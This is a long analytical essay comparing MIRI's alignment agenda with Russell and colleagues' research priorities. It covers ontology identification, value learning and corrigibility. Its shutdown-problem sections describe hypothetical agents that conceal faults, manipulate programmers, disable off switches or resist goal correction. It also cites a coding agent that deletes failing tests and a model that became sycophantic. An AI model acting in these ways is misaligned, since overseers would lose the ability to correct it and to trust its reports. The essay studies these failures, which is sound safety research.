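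The system might keep acting. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to a world where fundamental carbon atoms exist but haven't been found. It can run a press, which makes diamond only if the nuclear model is right, or it can search for the undiscovered atoms, which would yield 1,000 kilograms of diamond if they exist. The press scores 0, because the tool can't recognise what the press makes. The search scores 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001. The system therefore puts all its resources into the search, even though by its own estimate the search will almost certainly fail.

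A programmer who anticipated the nuclear model could add a rule that a nucleus with six protons counts as carbon. A rule for quantum mechanics would be harder to write, because a quantum model might not contain a list of particles to check. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to find the ontology of a goal in a given world model, and which kinds of world model make this possible. This problem arises even if the model never changes. An agent like Solomonoff's predictor only shifts weight between hypotheses it had from the start, but its designers still need a way to recognise diamond in each of them.

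### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc wanted programmers to write a utility function for one simple ontology they understood. Before anyone switched the agent on, a program would translate that function into every other ontology the agent might adopt. His paper works out the case of one old and one new model, both with a finite number of states. Each model specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and what the agent is likely to observe in each state.

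The method looks for a map *f* from the new model's states to the old model's states. The map can be uncertain, so *f*(*i* | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *i*. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

U′(*s*) = Σ *f*(*i* | *s*) · U(*i*),

where the sum runs over the old states.

To choose *f*, de Blanc also introduced a map *g* from the old states to the new ones, and looked for the pair of maps that would let each model best reproduce the other's predictions. The program uses *f* to translate a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and uses *g* to translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction. The program makes the same comparison in the other direction, and checks that the two models predict similar observations. It measures each disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence,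 which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. It then adjusts *f* and *g* a little at a time to minimize the total disagreement.

De Blanc tested this on a robot in a corridor. The robot can step left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Its model of the corridor has four places at first, but it then learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs of the program was roughly as follows.

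| Place in the five-place model | Matching place in the four-place model | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The robot still wants to stand at the right end, as expected, but the two models match only roughly inside the corridor. If the robot steps right from place 3, the new model puts it in place 4 with certainty. If we go through the old model using de Blanc's figures, the robot has only about a 36 per cent probability of being in place 4, and about a 50 per cent probability of having already reached the right end. No map could make the models agree completely, because the robot needs three steps to cross one corridor and four to cross the other.

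This matters for other goals. If the robot had wanted to stand in the old place 2, the same map would make the new place 2 worth 1 and place 3 worth about a half. The value for place 3 comes from the program's uncertainty about which places match, not from any statement by the designers that they would accept half-success there.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and it doesn't cover continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the map has to match every new state with some old state or mixture of old states. In the case of the souls, the method would still return a translation, with no built-in way to show that nothing in the new model corresponds to a soul. A very large remaining disagreement between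 the models might be a warning, but someone would have to decide how large is too large.

An agent can avoid the problem if its goal concerns only its own observations, as in reinforcement learning, where it tries to maximise a reward signal. The signal means the same thing to the agent whatever it comes to believe about physics. De Blanc rejected this approach because designers care about changes in the world, for which the signal is only a proxy. Russell and colleagues also expect sophisticated agents to try to control their reward signals directly. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

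### Learning goals from examples

Diamond was a stand-in for goals that people care about, which are far harder to define. MIRI released its report on value learning on 29 January 2015, the last of the six that supported the agenda. In it, Soares argued that programmers can't write such goals by hand. He discussed Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then have a powerful system bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares thought the powerful system would mostly build cheap animatronic figures that looked happy enough to set off the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

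The goal depends on how many happy-looking, human-shaped objects there are, but not on their size or moral worth. In ordinary life nearly all such objects are people, so nobody needs to mention the other two properties. But with 70,000 kilograms of material, a system could make 1,000 figures that weigh 70 kilograms each or 7 million that weigh 10 grams each, and the 7 million would score higher on the goal. Soares quotes Stuart Russell, who made the same point in 2014, that a system optimising some variables will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

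Adding rules doesn't help much. If the programmers insist on real humans, the system might drug those humans. If they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. The system still maximises the same count, so it moves on to the next method the rules allow.

Soares compares value learning to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats, but programmers can train a system on labelled examples. Value learning could work similarly, except that the system would have to classify outcomes, and it isn't obvious what a labelled outcome looks like. The programmers could label objects in the system's world model, but these labels would stop working when the model changes. They could instead label observations, and the system would then have to work out which things in the world the labels refer to.

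Soares thought the second option might help resolve an ontological crisis. The system could keep the labelled observations and reinterpret them each time it improved its world model. If the programmers had labelled pictures of a diamond, a system with a nuclear model could look for whatever had produced those pictures and find a lattice of six-proton nuclei. He considered this promising but far from ready to formalise. It would probably need a better understanding of world models with several levels, since people rarely think about the objects around them in terms of atoms.

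Labelled examples can also leave out something important. In a machine-learning parable, a program learns to detect tanks hidden in woods. It does very well on photographs held back for testing but fails on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to recognise brightness. A system that learns values from scenes of happy and suffering people could make a similar mistake if the examples never include a happy-looking machine.

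MIRI used the term "ambiguity identification" for having a system find the respects in which its training examples give no information and ask its operators about them. But there are endless gaps like this. Soares imagines a system that spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether the people need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest.

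A system that understood its operators could guess that they care more about brains than about the breeze. This motivates operator modelling, in which the system models its operator, extracts preferences from the model and acts on them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a model that could become arbitrarily accurate and still yield preferences. An early model might represent the operator as someone with wants and beliefs, but a later one might consist of neurons, with nothing labelled "preference". Operator modelling therefore has its own ontology identification problem, because the system would have to locate the operator's preferences among the neurons.

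### The problems in the priorities article

Russell and colleagues turn to value learning because values are hard to write down. They discuss inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's preferences from their behaviour, as one possible approach, and cite Russell's work on it, including a 2000 paper with Andrew Ng. An AI researcher could therefore connect a speculative problem to a technique that already had a literature.

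Suppose, for example, that someone takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent and leaves it at home when the chance is 10 per cent. Let carrying the umbrella have a disutility of 1 and getting wet a disutility of *w*. If the person is rational, then 0.3*w* is more than 1 and 0.1*w* is less than 1, so *w* is between about 3.3 and 10. A system could infer this range from the person's choices without being told how much they dislike rain.

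The answer depends on what the system assumes about the person. If the person misread the 30 per cent forecast as 60 per cent, taking the umbrella shows only that *w* is more than about 1.7. If they forgot the umbrella on the other day, there is no upper limit on *w*. Russell and colleagues suggest that other methods could start from different assumptions about how people think. They also mention methods inspired by how humans acquire ethical values, and indirect ways of specifying goals, which Bostrom had reviewed.

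Soares and Fallenstein called inverse reinforcement learning a good start, but noted that it assumes a person who maximises a reward defined on observations, and that the person has to be part of the world the system models. Neither reservation appears in the article. Ambiguity identification is also missing, so the article describes a system that watches people but not one that asks them questions.

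An earlier paragraph on validity comes closest to discussing ontological crises. In it, Russell and colleagues ask how learned versions of high-level human concepts would generalise, or fail to, in "radically new contexts". They add that reliably learned concepts could be used to define tasks and constraints for very capable systems. For example, if a system had a reliable concept of a person, its designers could forbid it to injure one. They note that little work had been done on the topic.

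The article's one source for this passage is a workshop paper by Tegmark, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge*. Tegmark argued that from a physicist's point of view, where everything is an arrangement of particles, it is hard to say what a goal such as protecting human life means. This is very close to an ontological crisis. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* also lists Tegmark's paper as further reading on value learning. But someone who read only the article's text would probably think of a more familiar machine learning problem, in which a system, like the tank detector, works on its training data but fails on something new.

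The two problems can occur separately. A diamond detector trained only on polished gems might fail to recognise a rough stone in a mine, even though its model of physics has not changed. The system with the nuclear model could fail on the same stone in the same room as the day before, because its description of the stone no longer contains the word "carbon".

The article leaves out ontology identification, even though it cites the MIRI report that covers it. One reason may be how MIRI presented the report. The abstract that MIRI published on 22 January 2015 describes its two problems as induction, which is learning about a universe that contains the agent, and interaction, which is learning to achieve goals there. Ontologies come up within the second problem, so someone summarising the report in half a sentence could easily have left them out.

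Ontology identification could also fit under verification, as part of the theory Russell and colleagues wanted of how specifications relate to physical states of affairs. Suppose a lift's program is proved never to move the lift while the variable `door_open` is true. Passengers are safe only if the variable is true whenever the physical door is open. An engineer can inspect the sensor. But if a system is supposed to protect people or make diamond, someone needs a theory of which physical states count as a person or a diamond.

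Russell and colleagues hoped that such a theory would let engineers use formal tools on many kinds of system, including theorem-provers and agents that settle for a good enough result. It might also let them show rigorously that a system can't take certain kinds of action. The theory would solve part of MIRI's problem, since programmers could use it to define "diamond" in terms of physical states. However, they would write that definition in terms of the physics they know, and MIRI's agent has to apply it after its own model of physics has advanced beyond theirs, possibly to one that no engineer can understand.

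### A requirement whose terms refer to nothing

Both headings rely on theorems of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ". It is hard to say which part of such a theorem fails in an ontological crisis.

One answer is that the assumption φ was false. The designers of the soul-saving system assumed that people have souls. If they had written this into φ, the theorem would be true but useless, like a guarantee for a cleaning robot that holds only if nobody moves the furniture. This explanation is reasonable for souls but less convincing for diamond, where the false assumption would be that matter ultimately consists of carbon and other atoms. Diamonds still exist even though that assumption is false, and the designers would want the system to keep working.

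When someone moves a chair in the cleaning robot example, φ fails, but anyone can still check whether the robot cleaned the floor. In an ontological crisis, the system can't check ψ because its model contains nothing for the words in ψ to refer to. Philosophers have long disagreed about sentences whose terms refer to nothing. Bertrand Russell held that "the present king of France is bald" is false, since France has no king, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. A system built on Russell's view would conclude that no outcome contains diamond, which is how Soares's system ends up searching for hidden atoms.

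One could also blame the requirement ψ, although the definition of diamond was correct by its writers' standards and chemists still use it. The robot vacuum cleaner's designers could rewrite their requirement in the same vocabulary, but the diamond-maker's designers can't rewrite theirs until they see the new model, which the system may adopt while it is running.

An ontological crisis is probably best described as a break in the connection between ψ and the system's model, rather than a fault in φ or ψ. The theorem form has no symbol for this connection. It treats φ as a statement about the environment, but during an ontological crisis the environment stays the same and the system's representation of it changes. The designers could add an assumption that the system will always represent carbon atoms in a way their tool can read. The crisis would then be a failure of φ again, but meeting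 the assumption would require either preventing the system from improving its model of physics or solving ontology identification.

Whether a goal should survive such a change depends on how the old terms relate to the new ones. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, discusses three possible relations: simple reduction, multiple realisability and incommensurability. Diamond is a case of simple reduction, because each carbon atom is a particular arrangement of smaller particles. A goal about pain may involve multiple realisability, since different physical states in different creatures might all be pain. The designers would then have to decide which states count. Theories are incommensurable when the terms of one have no adequate translation into the other. In that case, no fact about physics could settle what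 a goal means, so somebody has to choose a new goal.

Ontological crises still belong under validity in the broad sense, since the system meets its formal requirements but does something nobody wanted. Value learning fits better because it is a way of getting ψ right. But it changes the order of work, because engineers can't prove in advance that a system satisfies a goal it learns at runtime. They can only prove something about how it learns, and that proof would depend on φ including a correct account of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

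### Goals from human feedback

MIRI returned to part of value learning in Taylor et al. (2016), an agenda closer to ordinary machine learning that has ambiguity identification as the first of its eight topics. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites the priorities article and Soares's work among the earlier accounts of the problem that it builds on. It describes a plan for creating agents that behave as their users intend. The designers use feedback from users to train a reward model that predicts what those users want, then use reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well on that model.

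Developers of language models later adopted this procedure on a large scale, usually with comparisons as the feedback. A person sees two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

matches the choices that people make. If the scores differ by 1.1, for example, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 75 per cent of the time.

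In Soares's terms, the labels here attach to observations. This protects them from changes in the system's world model, because the reward model only needs the answer as input. But the reward model may therefore learn to recognise answers that people approve of, which is easier than learning what makes an answer good. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the difference in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a larger reward model in place of human judges. They trained a smaller reward model on the larger one's judgements and optimised a system against it. As they optimised harder, the scores from the smaller model kept improving, while those from the larger model rose at first and then fell.

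A commercial product showed a related failure in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings accurately reflected users' liking for agreeable answers in the moment, but they were a poor guide to what users wanted from the product.

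Feedback is harder still to interpret when people see only part of what a system did. Suppose a coding agent gets a program to pass its tests by deleting the ones that fail, and a reviewer who sees only the report "all tests pass" approves. Designers who assume the reviewer saw everything would conclude that the reviewer likes deleted tests. They would correctly conclude that the reviewer wants a working program if they instead modeled what the reviewer believed.

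This applies MIRI's operator modelling to the reviewer giving feedback, and it has a similar weakness. The designers can recover the goal unambiguously if the reviewer's beliefs, across all the reports they see, cover every combination of relevant features that can occur. If no report leads the reviewer to think about deleted tests separately from working programs, the designers can't tell from the feedback how much the reviewer minds the deletion.

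### Reading a model's concepts

Ontology identification reappeared under the same name in a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report is about "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a trained system to report things it represents internally but people can't observe. Its main example also involves a diamond, which an AI system guards in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief stole the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the predictor could represent the theft internally while forecasting video that appears to show the diamond still in place.

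ARC wanted to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One translates the predictor's internal state into human terms, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need the reporter's help.

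The report presents its research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. The builder tries increasingly rich training data, and the breaker eventually raises the problem of ontology identification. If the predictor's model of the world has nothing closely resembling a diamond, translating that model may be much more complicated than imitating a person, so training could favour the imitator. ARC identified this as a crucial part of the problem. In MIRI's version, the difficulty arose when the agent's model of physics changed in the future, whereas here the network may have had an unfamiliar ontology since training.

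In a forum discussion, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant doubts that a strong preference for simple reporters would help, because it could rule out an accurate translator, which may have to be complex enough to interpret a very large and sophisticated predictor. Another exchange concerns how a reporter would learn about human values. If it could learn to translate everything from a small set of objective questions, and if correct translation requires some understanding of human values, then those values must have come from somewhere other than the data. A reply suggests that they came from the assumption that there is one true boundary to find. The vault example shows how translation can depend on values, since whether a diamond that a thief has cut in two is "still there" depends partly on why the owner wanted to keep it.

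The problem would be much easier if different learners tended to form the same concepts. A network that had learned enough about the world would then contain something close to the human concept of a diamond, and a few labelled examples might be enough to locate it. Minyoung Huh and colleagues collected evidence for a version of this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared which items each network treated as similar. The similarities matched those in the vision models more closely when the language model was more capable, although neither kind of model had learned from the other. But the match was still weak, at about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open how much of the gap was noise.

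*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, a 2025 paper by Rishi Jha and colleagues, describes a method that closely resembles de Blanc's. It translates between the internal codes that different language models use for text, without any examples of the same text in both codes. Like de Blanc, Jha and colleagues trained maps in both directions and matched the two representations by their structure. They also required a text translated into the other code and back to end up close to where it started. De Blanc had applied his method to corridors with four and five places, while the newer one works on networks that nobody designed to be compatible.

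These networks all learned from text that people wrote, though, so it isn't surprising that they picked up human concepts. MIRI was worried about a system that finds a better description of the world than people have. The system would have no human text written in terms of that description to learn from, and de Blanc's requirement that both models make similar predictions becomes harder to meet the more the new model improves on the old one. A good match could show which part of a network responds to diamonds, but a system that searches hard for high scores will look for other things that produce the same response, as Soares expected a happiness-maximiser to do with its animatronic figures.

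## Is corrigibility the same thing as human control?

MIRI expected the first smarter-than-human systems to contain mistakes, so it wanted those systems to let people correct them. Russell and colleagues classified this problem, corrigibility, under "control", which looks like the most natural of their placements. But corrigibility concerns machines that have a reason to obstruct people, and the article also used "control" for situations in which the machine has no such reason.

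### Why a chess robot would avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

He argues that a robot that chooses actions by how much chess they lead to will give a low score to any action that lets someone turn it off. It would do this even without a fear of death, because a robot that is off plays no chess. Suppose it would play 1,000 more games if left on, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before the first. It can expect 900 games if it does nothing, and 995 if it spends the time of five games disabling the switch.

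Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said that the argument applies equally to any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or another design. He also doubted that barriers would help, since a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that audiences had shouted at him over a point his nine-year-old nephew could explain. He admitted some exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

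Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, such as staying in existence, raise the chance of achieving a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas most people file a tax return to get other things they want, and we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

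Bostrom thought that keeping one's goals was in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another copy pursues the same goal. A system's reason to keep its goals is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who wants to correct it than its reason to survive. For example, the robot vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt would collect 100 grams instead of 1,000 if its owner changed its goal to a clean floor. That correction is a loss of 900 grams when measured by its present goal. A robot that could foresee this loss would have a reason to prevent the correction, even if it understood perfectly what its owner had meant.

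Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program searches only among chess moves. Its goal has no meaning outside that search space, so extra computing power won't lead it to resist being unplugged. This is true of chess programs, and MIRI's researchers didn't dispute it. They expected trouble only from an agent with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code. The objection therefore limits the argument to systems that plan over the wider world, the kind that concerned MIRI.

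It is less clear how strong the tendency would be in such systems. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to do if its desires were selected at random. Gallow found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires, and leaving more options open later, but not towards everything on Bostrom's list. The bias towards keeping one's desires is the one that interferes with correction, so his analysis weakens the case for MIRI's problem less than the case for Bostrom's wider conclusions.

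### The shutdown problem

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the report on corrigibility in October, two months before the agenda. The report appeared at the same January 2015 workshop on AI and ethics as Tegmark's paper on physics and goals. Stuart Armstrong, one of its four authors, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Dewey did.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say a corrigible agent must meet at least four requirements. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents, which must be corrigible too.

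They considered two simple remedies and rejected both. One is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it listens to people. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, trusting that they can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because the mistake is in its rule for learning the goal, which it does not doubt.

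The other remedy is to penalise deception. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would then look for ways of misleading them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a design in which the agent never has an incentive to deceive, and so doesn't need to be restrained.

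To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a second function U_S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

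1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N when the button is unpressed and U_S when it is pressed. The agent's behaviour then depends on how many points a shutdown is worth. Suppose ordinary work brings 10 points, and the programmers are 50 per cent likely to press the button. The agent can give up 1 point to hide a fault from them, which lowers the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or to alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent.

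| Points for a shutdown | Expected score for ordinary work | For hiding a fault | For alarming the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If a shutdown is worth too little, the agent conceals its faults. If it is worth too much, the agent tries to get itself switched off, and an agent that can't reach its button might do something harmful so that its programmers press it. If a shutdown is worth 10 points, the most the agent can earn with the button unpressed, the agent does its work.

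Unfortunately, the right number of points to give for a shutdown changes with the agent's circumstances. If the agent wins a lottery and can now earn 100 points by working, 10 points for shutting down is far too few, and the agent again has a reason to hide its faults.

### Utility indifference, with numbers

Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, adjusts the value of a shutdown automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, *a*₁ is the agent's first action, *o* its observation and *a*₂ its second action:

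U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = U_N(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) if the button is unpressed,

U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = U_S(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) if the button is pressed,

where

*f*(*a*₁) = E[U_N | unpressed; *a*₁] − E[U_S | pressed; *a*₁].

E stands for the expected value, given the first action and whether the button is pressed. The correction *f* adds the value the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down.

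Suppose again that ordinary work is worth 10 points, and that U_S gives 2 points for a proper shutdown. Then *f* = 10 − 2 = 8. With the button pressed, the agent gets 2 + 8 = 10, the same as with the button unpressed. If it loses 1 point by hiding a fault, it gets 9 in both cases, so it gains nothing by hiding it. After the lottery win, *f* rises to 98 and the two cases are still equal.

The agent also shuts down when it sees the button pressed. By then it has already taken its first action and *f* is a fixed number, so only U_S can affect what it does next. The formula therefore meets the first condition, and no agent that uses it will give up even a tiny amount of utility just to change the probability of a press.

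It fails the condition about successors completely. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent can make the machines stop when someone presses the button, which takes a little extra effort, or leave that feature out. In their example, normal work is worth 9.9 with the feature and 10 without it. If someone presses the button, U_S gives 2 points when everything stops and −1,000 when the machines keep running.

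With the feature, *f* is 9.9 − 2 = 7.9, and a shutdown is worth 2 + 7.9 = 9.9. Without it, *f* is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, and a shutdown is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The agent leaves the feature out because *f* cancels the penalty in U_S, however large it is.

The other failure is that an agent using the formula chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of U_N given an unpressed button is 10. The formula also gives the agent 10 points when the button is pressed. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin and will shut the agent down half the time.

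An agent without an arm could get the same result by committing to do something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people rush to switch it off. Similarly, if its programmers tend to press the button after news that is good according to the flawed U_N, the agent has an incentive to change the programmers.

Soares and colleagues thought that this second fault might be repairable. The formula uses the probability of each coin result, given that the button is unpressed. A better formula might instead calculate what the agent would have earned if the button had not been pressed and the coin had landed as it did. The arm would then be worth 5 points, no more than watching. But this repair requires a sound theory of counterfactuals, which the priorities article puts under validity and doesn't connect with control.

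They were less hopeful about successors, because the technique depends on the compensation term. Armstrong's version avoids that failure, but its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a standard the formula doesn't meet. It requires an agent that wants to keep the switch and its effects even when it can modify itself.

The conditions also conflict with one another. An agent that "otherwise" maximises U_N won't use any resources to maintain its shutdown mechanism, while an agent that puts maintaining it above everything else might use all its resources checking it repeatedly. Nobody had said how much maintenance would be enough. The meaning of "shut down" is also unclear for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If its cranes stop at once, they may endanger people nearby, but if it dismantles the building first,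 part of the agent has to keep running for days.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) revives the case that Omohundro set aside. It proposes giving a system the final goal of being shut down, and replies to the worry that the system would manipulate people into shutting it down. A reply is necessary because, as the bottom row of the table shows, a system that values shutdown highly is safe only if the easiest way for it to be shut down is to do something its designers want.

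### Three problems under one heading

Russell and colleagues use automated vehicles as their main example for short-term control. A car that drives itself on the motorway may need to hand over to its driver when it reaches roadworks. If the driver takes eight seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 240 metres. Engineers have to work out when and how to warn the driver, and what the car should do if nobody responds.

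A car like this has no preference about who drives, because it doesn't compare keeping control with giving it up. The weak points in the handover are the driver's attention and the design of the warning. Making the car hand over control more readily wouldn't help if the driver were asleep.

In the long-term passage, the machine does have an incentive to avoid shutdown. It may also gather resources, because information, freedom of action and protection from disruption help with almost any task. Russell and colleagues suggest three lines of research: "domestic" goals of limited scope, the effect of discounting the future steeply, and experiments on simple systems that show the tendency.

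Suppose a system discounts the future by halving the value of a result for every day it has to wait. A factory that takes ten days to build and then produces 100 units is worth 100 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.1 units, today, so the system would choose to make one unit now with what it has. It would also lose little by its own standards if someone switched it off next week. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* includes discounting as a method for controlling the incentives of a general AI system that nobody trusts yet. But the same system would also give little weight to a disaster a month away.

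Soares and Fallenstein explain why low impact is hard to specify. An agent can't avoid affecting the physical world, because its own memory is physical. Even if the designers restrict it to its own hardware, the tracks on its circuit board can serve as a radio. Its actions will also influence its programmers, who influence the world in ways nobody can trace.

A domestic system may not be corrigible. One with the goal of keeping a single greenhouse at 20 degrees might take over no land or money, yet quietly disable its off switch, since that changes very little in the world. A system can also be corrigible without being domestic. It could buy up half a city in pursuit of a badly chosen goal and still stop when told to, but the people in charge would have to know what to look for and notice the problem in time.

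Corrigibility and human control differ mainly because control depends on what people know and can do, as well as on how the machine responds. A perfectly corrigible system with inattentive operators is out of control in the ordinary sense, like a car whose driver is asleep. People fully control a pocket calculator, even though it isn't corrigible in MIRI's sense, because it doesn't reason about its operators. Control requires corrigibility only when the machine could defeat an attempt to correct it.

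### How well the heading fits

Within those limits, the control heading matches what MIRI called error tolerance. Both concern whether people can still correct a system that somebody has already built wrong. Verification, validity and security don't start from the assumption that the system was built wrong.

Control in the article's sense begins once a system is running, but corrigibility has to be designed in before anyone switches the system on, because a system that already has a reason to resist may not accept the change. A failure of corrigibility can also be a failure of validity. The designers of the building-site agent could write a requirement that it shut down when someone presses the button, and prove that it meets the requirement, but the cranes would keep moving because the requirement didn't cover them.

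The larger difference is in what "corrigible" describes. Soares and Fallenstein asked what sort of reasoning could reflect that an agent is incomplete and "potentially flawed in dangerous ways". Soares and colleagues hoped for a system that somehow understands this about itself, and said that nobody was close to formalising such an agent. Russell and colleagues called a system corrigible if it didn't exhibit certain behaviours, such as avoiding deactivation.

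By that definition, a system that has never thought of disabling its button is corrigible, and so is one that would disable it but can't find a way. MIRI specifically didn't want the second kind. In its agenda, MIRI aims for reasoning that creates no incentive to deceive, and says that a system that tries to deceive and fails is not good enough. The article's definition also omits the active half of MIRI's requirements, which is that a system report a broken button and make sure its successors have a button.

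On the other hand, an experimenter can use the article's definition, because it only requires watching whether a program interferes with a switch. Nobody in 2015 could have tested whether a program reasoned as if it might be flawed. For the computer scientists who read *AI Magazine*, the article's definition was probably the better introduction to the problem.

The two documents also give different impressions of how the work was going. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a formalisation of corrigibility "remains elusive", while Russell and colleagues wrote that theoretical and practical work on it "appears tractable and useful". These statements are compatible, because MIRI also considered its topics tractable, in the sense that a researcher could start on them straight away, and the shutdown problem was meant to be a small first step. But Russell and colleagues also cite Soares and colleagues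 for the claim that it may be possible to design utility functions so that a system won't try to avoid shutdown. A reader who didn't look up the reference would have thought the result was encouraging, when in fact Soares and colleagues had tried to design such functions, found that the best candidate failed, and suggested that perhaps no simple combination of two utility functions would work.

### Interruptions and off switches in 2016

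The first results to attract wide attention came in 2016, when Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* whether a learning system would learn to avoid interruptions because of how earlier interruptions had affected its rewards.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. Suppose carrying is worth 10 points and sorting 6, and rain cuts short half of the carrying trips, which then earn nothing. Carrying now earns only 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, even though its operators only wanted to protect it from the rain.

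Whether interruptions bias what a robot learns depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of a situation from the best action available there, even if the robot takes a different one. An interruption that forces the robot to act differently therefore doesn't lower its estimate for the action it would have chosen. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the actions the robot actually takes, so interruptions do bias it, but Orseau and Armstrong found a simple modification that prevents this.

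The guarantee covers what the robot learns in the long run, and assumes that the robot keeps exploring everything often enough despite the interruptions. It doesn't cover a system that understands what the button is for and makes plans about it, which is the case *Corrigibility* considers.

Russell worked on that case with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off.

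If the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person, acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows their own preferences will allow the good action and stop the bad one, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot gains 4 points by leaving the switch alone, because it would learn from a press that the action was bad. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* had asked whether a high degree of uncertainty could serve as a safety mechanism, and in this model it does.

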